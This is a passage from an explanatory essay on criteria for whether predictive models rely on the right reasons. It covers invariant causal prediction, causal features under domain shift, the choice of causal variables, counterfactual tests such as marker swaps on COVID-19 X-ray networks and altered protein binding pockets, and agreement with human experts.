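Scientists who can't run the experiment can still learn something about causes if they have data from several environments. If the equation for *y* includes all its direct causes, then the distribution of *y* given those causes stays the same when other things change. For example, patients with exposure *x* have severity *x* + *e* at any hospital, but the likely severity given the blood test result depends on the laboratory.

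Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a method. For every possible set of features, including the empty set, they test whether the outcome has the same distribution given those features in every environment. They keep the sets that pass and return only the features that all of these sets share.

With probability at least 1 − *α*, every feature the method returns is a direct cause. The set of true direct causes is invariant, so a test with error rate *α* wrongly rejects it with probability at most *α*. The method returns only features common to all the accepted sets, so whenever the test accepts the true set, everything returned belongs to it, even if the tests of other sets go wrong. The guarantee doesn't limit how many causes the method may miss.

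Suppose two hospitals have data on the infection, with enough patients to make the tests reliable. In one version, the hospitals use the same test, with *s* = 1, but exposure has a variance of 1 at one hospital and 4 at the other. In another version, exposure has the same distribution at both, but one hospital's laboratory reports results on a reversed scale, so *s* = −1 there.

| Features in the set | Exposure varies more at one hospital | One laboratory reverses the scale |
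|---|---|---|
| None | Rejected | Accepted |
| Exposure | Accepted | Accepted |
| Reading | Rejected | Rejected |
| Exposure and reading | Accepted | Rejected |
| **Shared by all accepted sets** | **Exposure** | **None** |

When exposure varies more at one hospital, so does severity, and the empty set fails. Exposure passes with or without the reading, so the method returns exposure. When only the scale changes, severity has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the empty set passes. The method then returns nothing, because the empty set shares no features with the other sets.

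An empty result therefore means that the data do not single out any feature as a cause. The outcome can still have causes among the features, as exposure causes severity in both versions. With only one environment the result is always empty, because there is no other environment to compare the outcome with. The result can also be empty when two features are so similar that either can replace the other, because one accepted set then contains the first feature and another contains the second instead.

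Finding that no set passes is more worrying because it suggests that an assumption is false, though Peters and colleagues treat this as an empty result too. There may be a hidden confounder, or the environments may differ in how the outcome arises from its causes. If the assumptions fail and a wrong set happens to pass, the guarantee no longer holds for the direct causes, although under further conditions the method will still usually return only direct or indirect causes.

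The method does not require researchers to know how the environments differ, which makes it attractive when the mechanism is unknown. Peters and colleagues tried it on the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, using 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They looked for pairs of genes in which one influences the other, and checked the results against deletions they had held out. Of the eight pairs they could check, six (75%) were correct, compared with 9.2% for random guessing. Only one or two of the top eight pairs from each of several rival methods were correct.

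Six correct pairs out of eight is impressive, but roughly 9% of the about nine million possible pairs would have counted as correct, and the method missed nearly all of them. This was partly because the researchers set a very strict threshold. When they relaxed a check on how well the models fitted, the method returned 21 pairs, nine of them correct.

The researchers also looked for causes of getting a college degree among 4,739 American pupils. They split the pupils by whether they lived within ten miles of a four-year college, tested all 8,192 subsets of 13 features, and accepted 1,565. Only two features, the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree, had an effect clearly different from zero in every accepted subset. That seems plausible, but nobody knows the true causes well enough to check it.

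Testing every set is impossible for images, which have thousands of pixels that mean little on their own. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead trains a model to compute new features from the input, such that one predictor using them is the best possible in every training environment. If one laboratory reverses its scale, the best way to use the blood test differs between the hospitals, so the trained model should not rely on the test. But if only exposure varies, the same combination of exposure and reading is best at both hospitals. Nothing in the training then stops the model from using the test, and it will fail at a third hospital where the scale is reversed.

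### Effects as evidence

The blood test illustrates a problem with the causal criterion. The test result is an effect of the illness, not a cause, so under the criterion a model that relies on it has the wrong reason. But doctors routinely diagnose illnesses from their effects. Nothing on an X-ray causes pneumonia, so if the criterion is applied strictly, even an expert radiologist who correctly diagnoses pneumonia from the X-ray is right for the wrong reasons.

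In the infection example, ignoring effects doubles a model's expected squared error when *s* is 1. The best prediction of severity is then (*x* + *r*)/2, the average of exposure and the reading. Its error is (*e* − *u*)/2, so its expected squared error is 0.5. Predicting from exposure alone leaves all of *e* as error, for an expected squared error of 1.

If we keep using (*x* + *r*)/2 at a laboratory with a different *s*, the expected squared error becomes [(1 − *s*)² + (2 − *s*)² + 1]/4.

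| Response of the test, *s* | Error using exposure and reading | Error using exposure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.38 | about 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |

Exposure alone predicts better when *s* is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62. In the second case, the model's predictions change too much in response to the test. If *s* could be anything, exposure alone would be the safe choice, since its error never exceeds 1. But the test has to change a great deal before ignoring it reduces the error.

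Even at *s* = −1, the reading is good evidence. Someone who knew the scale was reversed could predict severity with (*x* − *r*)/2, again with an error of 0.5. The original model goes wrong there because its formula depends on the test working as it did before.

We could repair the criterion by accepting effects as well as causes. This would still exclude the metal token, but it would let in the chest tube, which is an effect of a collapsed lung because doctors insert one to treat it. For patients who haven't been treated yet, the tube's *s* is 0. It would be better to accept an effect only if its link to the outcome holds wherever people will use the model. This criterion is well defined even if nobody knows the mechanism, as long as someone lists the environments.

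The repaired criterion may also accept the turned posture from the earlier hospital example. If the illness makes patients lie that way, posture is always a reliable sign of it. Doctors might still object to a model that uses posture, but only if they want it to do more than diagnose. The original criterion is the right one for treatment, because changing a patient's posture does not cure the illness.

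*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. One symptom looks different in people with a different skin tone, while the other may be the same in everyone. In the paper's simplified equations, a model that uses only the causes has an expected squared error of 1 in the new population. Adding the stable symptom reduces this to 0.5, so using only the causes is never the best choice in this example. Adding both symptoms gives an error of 1/3 + *t*²/9, where *t* is the size of the change between the populations. Including both is therefore best until *t* reaches about 1.22, after which it is better to leave out the unstable one.

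### Whether causes predict better in new environments

Many researchers have hoped that models that use only the causes of an outcome to predict it would generalize better to new environments. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks, such as predicting diabetes, unemployment, voting and death in hospital. Each task had data from several environments, so they could train models in some and test them in others.

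They sorted the features using published research, official guidance and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider "arguably causal" group added features with a plausible effect and features that may both affect the outcome and be affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features included education and former smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Five of the tasks also had a separate group for likely effects, which for diabetes included high blood pressure.

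In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were the most accurate in both the training and new environments, allowing for statistical error. Models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the causal features came last. In seven tasks, models trained on causal features did little more than give the most common answer every time. Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either, and the drop in accuracy from training to new environments was often smaller for models that used every feature.

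The likely effects were poor predictors by themselves, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new environments. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks. The infection example would lead us to expect this if the effects respond in roughly the same way everywhere.

Methods that search for invariance automatically did not help either. In the eight tasks with enough environments to try it, invariant risk minimization was no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features. Peters and colleagues' method returned any causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though Nastl and Hardt reasonably take that number to be an effect.

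The one exception to the general pattern was a task that involved predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in new environments improved when the researchers removed the feature that recorded which skill the question tested. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception does not support the causal models.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study did not really test the theory. They looked at the three tasks where the causal models were furthest behind and found that many of the supposedly causal features were unstable. In the income task, for example, the relationship of place of birth and race to income varied considerably between environments, while many non-causal features hardly changed. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there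 were hidden confounders.

This reply is partly convincing. The theory guarantees stability only for the complete set of direct causes, and leaving out one cause can make the relation between another cause and the outcome unstable. Nastl and Hardt had to choose from the features in each dataset, and in the hospital mortality task they called five of 7,491 features causal. A cause can also have different effects in different circumstances. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California. The causal labels came from expert opinion, which may be mistaken, so the study compares features that experts believe to be causes with all the features.

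But if the reply counted every unstable feature as mislabeled or confounded, no test could ever refute the claim that causes are stable. And people who choose features in practice normally have to work with incomplete lists and uncertain labels. Nastl and Hardt say that their results contradict the idea that the theory's assumptions hold in data like these, not the theory itself.

To show when causes do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome *y* = *ax* + *s***b**·**r** + noise, where *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a list of non-causal ones, and *a* and **b** are fixed weights. They trained models at *s* = 1. Models using all the features did better when *s* stayed at 1, but models using only *x* did better when *s* changed to −1. The result is correct, but the example is awkward. If we read the equation as structural, **r** is among the causes of *y*, and changing *s* alters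 how *y* arises from its causes, which the theory explicitly excludes. The blood test example leads to the same conclusion without this problem, because its *s* is in the equation for *r*.

Kostin and colleagues consider a hospital with two models trained elsewhere, one of which uses only features that should be stable, and ask how many of its own patients with known outcomes the hospital needs to benefit from the better model. They prove that for linear models the number is roughly 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' expected squared errors at that hospital. With far fewer patients, no method can reliably do as well as the better model. Picking the model that scores better on those patients may require as many as 1/Δ². Their own procedure achieves 1/Δ, although it also needs a minimum number of patients that grows with the number of features.

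In the infection example, Δ is 2.5 when *s* is −1, but only about 0.1 when *s* is 0.3. In the second case, the hospital would need roughly 26 times as many patients before it benefited, and it would lose less by choosing wrongly. So knowing the causes helps most when environments differ greatly. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best results only when the shift was strong.

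A correct but incomplete list of causes can be especially risky. In a version of the skin cancer example, Kostin and colleagues suppose that only one of the two causes varied between the training environments. Peters and colleagues' method then correctly returns only that cause, but the error of a model that uses it alone grows without limit as the other cause changes. Invariant risk minimization uses every feature, including the unstable symptom, so its error has no limit either.

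These studies show that success in new environments is poor evidence that a model relies on causes, but none of them shows that causes are the wrong features for someone who wants to intervene.

### How causes depend on the choice of variables

So far we have assumed that the variables are settled and that we only need to ask which of them are causes. In an unfamiliar field, we also have to choose the variables.

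Some of this dependence is harmless. If exposure makes people ill only by raising the number of microbes in the blood, exposure stops being a direct cause of severity once scientists add that number to their list of variables. It is still an indirect cause, because changing it would still change severity. Woodward counts something as a cause if it qualifies under at least one choice of variables, so adding a variable cannot stop it from being a cause.

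Total cholesterol is a harder case. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who find that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the example, each kind is either high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other is low.

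| HDL | LDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Suppose a doctor asks what would happen if everyone's total cholesterol were medium. A diet that achieves this with high HDL gives a 10% risk of heart disease, and one that achieves it with high LDL gives 80%. With the proportions that Spirtes and Scheines assume, the risk in the whole population is about 48%, so the same change in total cholesterol could prevent or cause a great deal of heart disease. A randomized trial would not reveal the problem, because it would measure the effect of whichever diet the researchers happened to use.

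A model that predicts heart disease from total cholesterol therefore has no definite status under the causal criterion. Whether changing total cholesterol to medium would raise or lower the risk depends on how it is changed, so the question is incomplete until someone specifies the method. People who have never heard of HDL and LDL can't notice this. The question about the smell model of 1850 did have an answer, although nobody knew it. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in this example, and discusses the view that researchers should use only variables on which interventions are well defined.

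Allowing for such ambiguity makes it harder to learn about causes. Spirtes and Scheines list twelve questions about how changing one variable affects another, and ask which of them an algorithm could answer reliably from observations. If the algorithm can assume that no intervention is ambiguous, it can correctly answer "no effect" to six of them. Without that assumption, four of those six answers become "can't tell".

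But total cholesterol can sometimes serve as a cause. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the risks of heart disease to 10%, 30% and 80% for low, medium and high totals, whatever the mix of HDL and LDL. Setting the total to medium then has the same effect on heart disease however a doctor does it. So whether a broad variable can serve as a cause depends partly on the world, not just on convention.

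This suggests choosing variables by grouping detailed states that have the same effect. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) applies this rule to images, where single pixels mean little and the useful features are patterns that may have no name. It looks for the feature of an image that causes some behavior in a human or other observer. Two images belong in the same group if showing either one would make the behavior equally likely. The resulting feature contains all the information in the image that causally affects the behavior.

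The rule gives sensible results for cholesterol. In the first example, the four combinations of HDL and LDL have four different risks, so the rule keeps them separate. In the second, the two medium combinations have the same risk, so the rule produces three groups, which match the low, medium and high totals.

Finding the groups by experiment alone could take an intervention for every possible image. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt prove that, except in rare coincidences, images that lead to the same prediction of the behavior in observational data also have the same effect on it. Researchers can therefore group images by what they predict, test the effect of one image from each group, and merge the groups whose effects are the same.

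The groups depend on which effect the researchers care about, so *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) defines this kind of grouping only relative to a named effect. Spirtes and Scheines include another disease that depends on HDL alone. Total cholesterol remains ambiguous for that disease even in the second example, where it is a good variable for heart disease.

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016), the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects more generally that Woodward's account places too few constraints on variables to explain why scientists often prefer a broad explanation to a detailed one. Grouping states by their effects is one possible constraint, and it gives a definite answer once someone has chosen the outcome and the most detailed description available. But it does not show that this description is detailed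 enough. For example, researchers who had measured only total cholesterol could not split it into HDL and LDL by regrouping its values.

Editing an X-ray can change a radiologist's diagnosis or a model's, so some pattern of pixels is a cause of each. But the edit does not change the patient's lungs. Editing can therefore identify the features that cause a diagnosis, but it cannot show whether those features are good evidence of the disease, because that depends on how the disease affects the image.

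## Counterfactual tests

Anyone with a copy of a model can edit part of an X-ray and see whether the model's answer changes. It is harder to find out whether the answer would still be correct if the world had been different, for example if the patient had been healthy. That also depends on what the X-ray would have looked like, which we can't learn from the model.

The counterfactual criterion counts a model's reason as right if its answer would change when the relevant facts changed, and only then. A model can fail by changing its answer when nothing relevant has changed, as networks trained to find COVID-19 on X-rays did. It can also fail by keeping its answer when something relevant has changed, as programs that predict how molecules attach to proteins did.

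### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers came to this kind of question while trying to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, which is called the sensitivity condition. (In medicine, "sensitivity" means the share of ill patients whom a test detects.) Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock that shows noon, and it happens to be noon. Her belief is true but not sensitive, because at ten past she would still have believed it was noon. Nozick also required that a person with a true belief would still hold it in slightly different circumstances where it was still true.

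In Ernest Sosa's standard objection, someone drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of an apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. She would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way, so her belief is not sensitive. But most people would say that she knows where the bag is going.

Sosa instead proposed a safety condition, which roughly requires that a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false. The belief about the bag is safe if chutes hardly ever snag, but the belief about the clock is unsafe because the woman could easily have looked a few minutes later and been wrong about the time.

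Duncan Pritchard's objection to safety uses the case of Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer that fluctuates at random. A hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches whatever the thermometer shows. Temp's beliefs are safe, in that they could not easily be false, but the thermometer isn't measuring anything. A diagnostic model would be in a similar position if doctors always recorded whatever diagnosis it gave. Its answers could not easily differ from the records, whatever was happening in the patients' lungs.

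Both conditions are about beliefs, but we can apply them to a model by replacing "believe" with "answer". Neither requires knowing how the outcome comes about, so they look promising when the mechanism is unknown. But both depend on which alternative circumstances we consider, and those are hard to choose without some theory.

### Invariance to what should not matter

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave a formal version of the "only then" part of the criterion. Let *X* be the input and *Z* something that should not affect the answer. *X*(*z*) is the input we would have seen if *Z* had been *z* and everything else had stayed the same. Counterfactual invariance means that the answer of the predictor, *f*, stays the same whichever value *Z* takes:

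*f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′))

The prediction must be the same for every pair of values *z* and *z*′, except in cases that have probability zero. For example, a program that judges whether a restaurant review is positive should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

Somebody has to decide what belongs in *Z*, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review. They say that whether the program may use the film's genre depends on the application.

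Applying the definition does not require knowing the whole mechanism. Veitch and colleagues divide the input by how its parts relate causally to *Z* and to the outcome, without specifying what the parts are. Researchers can therefore apply the definition to an X-ray network that should ignore the letters on the film without knowing how the virus damages the lungs. They do need to know that the letters don't affect the lungs and that the disease affects the film, not the other way round.

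When researchers can't produce pairs of inputs that differ only in *Z*, they must look for signs of invariance in ordinary data, and the right sign depends on the direction of causation. Suppose a network detects pneumonia perfectly from the lungs and ignores which hospital a film came from. If 30% of patients are ill at one hospital and 1% at another, the network will label 30% of patients ill at the first and 1% at the second, so a test that required equal rates would penalize it. Because the disease affects the film, the correct test compares the network's answers across hospitals separately for ill and healthy patients.

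Equal overall rates can be the right check when the input affects the outcome, as when the text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful. In an experiment on Amazon reviews where the outcome affected the text instead, training a model to pass this check made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than ordinary training did.

A model can also pass the correct check without being invariant. If changing the letters on the film raised the network's score for half the ill patients and lowered it for the other half, the overall distribution of scores could stay the same. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of observational data.

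Even a model that is truly invariant may not be right for the right reasons. A model that gives the same answer to every input is invariant to everything, and the researchers ended up with some models like this when they enforced the check too strongly. Requiring invariance can also exclude good evidence. For example, enthusiastic customers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which other customers find more helpful. A model that must be invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if it is useful everywhere.

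### X-rays with swapped markers

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) pointed out that many of these groups had obtained their X-rays with COVID-19 from different sources than those without it. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

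They trained similar networks on two datasets. In one, the 408 positive films came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative films from the NIH. In the other, all the films came from the region of Valencia in Spain, but the 1,596 positive ones came from several hospitals and the 96,270 negative ones from a single hospital in an earlier collection. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis, gives a fuller account of the study with these scores, where 0.5 is guessing:

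| Training data | New films from the same sources | Films from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Journals, websites and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. The drop doesn't show which features were responsible, so the researchers made attribution maps, which show how much each part of an X-ray influenced the answer. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side.

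To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative film, leaving the lungs in both unchanged. On the negative film, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.0001% to almost exactly 50%. On the positive film, it fell from 99.995% to 98.8%.

Pasting anything into a picture might change a network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. Their *p*-values imply that none of these lowered the positive film's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative film's score more. This control makes the experiment convincing. One pair of films is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but DeGrave reports that the effect also appeared in a random sample of films.

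The networks also used the patient's position. In the positive films, the shoulders tended to be at the upper edge. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative film into the top corners, the estimated probability that the patient was positive rose from about 0.001% to 0.8%. The network would still have classified the patient as negative, so the test is evidence that position influenced the estimate but not that it caused a wrong diagnosis.

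To remove the markers, the researchers cropped the films to their central 75% and trained new networks, but these did no better on the other dataset. DeGrave attributes this to many redundant shortcuts in the films, so a network without the markers could use others. Networks improved more when the positive and negative training films came from the same hospitals over the same period. Trained on about a twentieth as many films as in the Valencia dataset, these networks scored 0.80 on the journal, website and NIH films, compared with 0.70 before.

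Some shortcuts still worked at new hospitals, including some cues from patient positioning. A patient's sex could be another, since more of the positive patients were men in both datasets and networks could identify sex from an X-ray very accurately in both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

### Proteins with altered binding sites

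Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein, which is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the drug molecule's position together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered pockets so that the molecule should no longer fit, and checked whether it moved in the predictions of AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1.

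Their main example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in the pocket. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids whose side chains touched the ATP. They tried glycine, which has almost no side chain, then phenylalanine, which is bulky and would fill the pocket, and finally amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. For the last of these, they measured the difference between two amino acids as

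*d* = √[(Δ*p*/σ*ₚ*)² + (Δ*v*/σ*ᵥ*)²]

where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume, and σ*ₚ* and σ*ᵥ* are the standard deviations of those differences. They also left the protein alone and replaced the negative part of the ATP with positively charged groups. To check what physics implies, they simulated each case.

| Change | Chance of being bound in the simulation | What the models predicted |
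|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| Glycine | 42% | All four kept it there in much the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | RoseTTAFold and Chai-1 kept it inside; the others still favored the pocket |
| Unlike amino acids | 0% | All four kept it in the pocket |
| ATP with a charge of +3 | 0% | AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out; the others hardly moved it |

Several predictions for the altered pockets had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The models' training data included the structure of CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the pocket changes on MEK1, a protein whose structure with its drug was not in that data. Three of the models put the drug in nearly the right place before the changes and kept it there afterwards.

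They also changed the pockets of 285 protein complexes and ran AlphaFold3 on them. In more than half of those it had originally predicted correctly, the molecule stayed within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a meter) of its original position. AlphaFold3's confidence score was of little help in spotting these cases. Among predictions with a score above 80, 42% to 52% kept the original position, depending on the change, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

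Masters and colleagues suggest a simple explanation. Most of these models receive a list of related proteins and similar known structures along with the sequence. Replacing a few amino acids probably doesn't change which relatives the search finds, so much of the input would stay the same. This doesn't excuse the failure, since a chemist asking about a real mutant would give the model the same kind of input.

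The models can still be quite accurate on natural proteins. Masters and colleagues cite a benchmark on which AlphaFold3, without being told where the pocket was, put about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms of their true positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. But a model that had only memorized where molecules bind on similar proteins might also be this accurate. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data.

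Newer models seem to have related problems. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes in the shapes of mutated proteins and found that AlphaFold3 and the newer Boltz-2 were about equally inaccurate, especially for mutations with large effects. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined the full range of structures that Boltz-2 generates and found some real physics along with a bias toward structures close to the training data. The MEK1 structure that Masters and colleagues used as an unseen case predates Boltz-2's training cutoff, and Hasyim thinks Boltz-2 probably memorized it. Testers therefore need new, unseen proteins for each generation of models.

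### Choosing the changes

In these experiments, researchers had to know what should happen after each change. DeGrave and colleagues needed very little theory. They had to know that a letter on an X-ray film doesn't cause infection, which they could tell from how hospitals make X-rays without understanding the disease. Masters and colleagues needed to know some physics, such as that like charges repel and that two atoms can't occupy the same space.

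Even with good theory, the right response can be hard to determine. Masters and colleagues expected ATP to leave a pocket made of glycine, but in their own simulation it was still bound 42% of the time, down from 61%, so a model that leaves it in the pocket is not clearly wrong. They also altered glucose by adding methyl groups, which should weaken its attachment to a protein. Chai-1 moved the glucose out of the pocket after the first methyl group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose was bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% of the time with two. By that standard, the three models that hardly moved it after one group did better than Chai-1. The simulation is itself a theory with its own approximations, so a laboratory measurement would be a better standard.

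In other cases, there is no theory to use. DeGrave describes networks that can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult. Other researchers designed features by hand to find out how the networks do this, but those features explained only part of the accuracy, and the networks may not use them. If blurring the smallest blood vessels in the photograph changed a network's answer, we would know that the network relies on something in those vessels. But unless we knew how sex affects the retina, we couldn't say whether the answer should have changed.

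One might try to learn the right changes from data. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make COVID-negative chest X-rays look positive and the reverse. It altered the cloudiness of the lungs, but also the markers and the edges of the film, because all of these differed between the two groups. The researchers could separate the sign of disease from the shortcuts because they already knew what COVID-19 does to lungs. A similar network trained on retinal photographs would produce differences between men's and women's images, but nobody could sort all of them this way.

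It is usually easier to test whether the network relies on things that should not matter. If two cameras photograph the same eye, the network should predict the same sex from both pictures, because the choice of camera has no effect on a person's sex. This test requires knowledge of cameras but not of retinas. It can rule out some bad reasons, but it can't show that the remaining ones are good.

Researchers also have to decide whether an edited input is realistic enough for the program's answer to be informative. Moving a patient's shoulders into the corners of a film produces a body that will never appear in a hospital. Researchers can sometimes alter what is being photographed instead of editing the picture. DeGrave cites a study that compared a skin cancer program's answers before and after researchers drew on patients' skin with surgical ink. The ink affected the answers, and the pictures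 were undoubtedly realistic.

A less obvious choice is what to keep fixed. It determines whether a network that reads the markers would have been right if a patient with COVID-19 had been healthy. If we change only the lungs on the film, the marker stays the same and the network is wrong. But if the patient had been healthy, no journal would have printed the film. A healthy patient's film in this dataset would have come from the NIH, with an NIH marker, so if we let the source change too, the network is right.

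Philosophers call the second way of reasoning "backtracking", because it starts from a changed fact and works back to what must have happened earlier. They usually exclude it when they evaluate conditions like Nozick's. Veitch and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by stating which variable changes and keeping everything else fixed. The question of whether the model would have been right has no single answer until someone specifies the change in this way, just as changing total cholesterol had no single effect. The question then has a definite answer, even if nobody knows the mechanism that determines it.

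### What failing and passing show

When a change we are sure is irrelevant alters a model's answer, the model depends on something it should ignore. We can know this without knowing the disease's mechanism. The model may also depend on other things. After the swap, the network still gave the positive film a 98.8% chance of COVID-19, so something other than the original marker must have accounted for that prediction.

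A model's failure to respond to a change that we think is relevant is harder to interpret, because either the model or our theory of what is relevant may be wrong. Suppose an examiner in 1850 who believed in miasma tested a forecasting model by covering up the smell of a sewer. He would expect the model to predict less disease. A model that tracked the contaminated water would correctly keep predicting an outbreak, and he would mark it as a failure. Masters and colleagues are in a much stronger position, because a great deal of independent evidence supports the physics of electric charge.

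A model can pass a counterfactual test by reproducing structures it memorized in training. Hasyim gave Boltz-2 a protein called p38α, which has two pockets, and a compound that can bind in either. With that compound alone, Boltz-2 put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added another compound that occupies the main pocket, Boltz-2 put the original compound in the other pocket 99.99% of the time. A model that had learned the physics would respond this way. But the training data included structures of both arrangements, one of them with a close relative of the added compound, so Boltz-2 could also have passed through memorization.

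An edited input with a known correct answer is formally one more test case. Passing a hundred such tests shows that the model is reliable over those hundred changes, but a model that had memorized the answers would also pass. The tests are still more useful than tests on a hundred ordinary patients. An edited case can include a combination that never occurs naturally, such as a lesion in a patient who lies flat. And unlike an ordinary accuracy score, comparing the original and edited inputs, which differ in only one respect, shows whether that difference changes the model's answer.

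The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of features. When ten yes-or-no features always coincide, 1,022 combinations are missing, and changing one feature at a time covers only 20 of them. Testing one feature at a time can also miss a shortcut that has a backup. Suppose a network outputs "COVID-19" if either the marker or the edge of the film looks like those in the positive films. Replacing the marker on a positive film would then change nothing, because the edge would be enough. Adding a positive film's marker to a negative film would change the output and reveal the shortcut. This may be partly why DeGrave and colleagues' swap affected the negative film so much more than the positive one.

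Passing a counterfactual test is more informative when there is a good theory to draw on. Physics predicts what should happen for an unlimited range of charges and shapes, so testers can draw new cases from that range at random, and a model that keeps passing probably handles most of the rest. For retinas, nobody can describe the range of relevant changes, so testers can't sample from it, and a pass gives much less reason to expect success on untried changes.

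A model might pass every test within such a range and still work differently from the world, as the snowdrift formula does. Changing the number of days will never reveal the difference, and only someone who already knew that the drift grows day by day would think to test the formula by removing one day's snow.

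## Agreement with human experts as the test

Under the human-agreement criterion, experts see a model's reason and say whether they accept it. This may seem simpler than designing a good counterfactual test, since that also takes expert knowledge.

### When human judgment makes an answer right

How much agreement with human experts should count depends on what the model predicts. Suppose a model sorts remarks into polite and rude. A remark is polite largely because people take it that way, so if nearly everyone in a community finds it rude, no further fact could prove them wrong. Whether the word "kindly" is a good reason to call a remark polite also depends on how people hear it.

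"Cow" works partly the same way. Biologists could test an animal's DNA, but a program that labels photographs has to match what people mean by the word. People call the animal a cow whether it stands in a meadow or on a beach, so grass is a bad reason for a program to choose that label, by the same standard that decides whether the label is correct.

Death, pain and how strongly a drug binds to a protein don't depend on expert opinion. Experts may be very good judges of these things, but their judgment is only evidence, and it can be wrong even when they all agree.

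Medical datasets often mix the two kinds of answer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested models on X-rays from Hanoi whose labels came from a consensus of five radiologists. The label depends on the radiologists' agreement, even though the presence of a tumor does not. If all five miss a tumor, a model that finds it is marked wrong.

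### The case for asking experts

Even where their opinion is only evidence, experts often know about causes that the data do not show. Doctors could tell that asthma does not protect pneumonia patients, even though hospital records suggested it did. In McCormick's terms, their knowledge rules out some of the mechanisms that fit the records.

Ross and colleagues measured how much such a hint can help. Their network needed almost 10,000 of the tiny colored images to reach 95% accuracy, but fewer than 100 when they penalized it for using any pixels except the four corners. They also added four iris flower measurements to each record in a breast tumor dataset, matched so that the measurements helped predict the diagnosis. When they removed the flower measurements from the test records, the network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81%. After they had penalized the network for using those measurements,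 removing them made almost no difference. Giving this hint doesn't require knowing what causes cancer.

Another argument is that people must be able to check and contest decisions. If a program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend because of a conviction he never had, he can point out the error, but he can't dispute a pattern in 500 numbers that nobody can name. This is a good argument for using models whose reasons people can understand, perhaps even if they are less accurate. However, it concerns how courts and hospitals should treat people, and gives no grounds to think an understandable reason is more closely connected to the outcome.

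### How to train for agreement

To make a model's reasons match an expert's, Ross and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimizes, called the loss:

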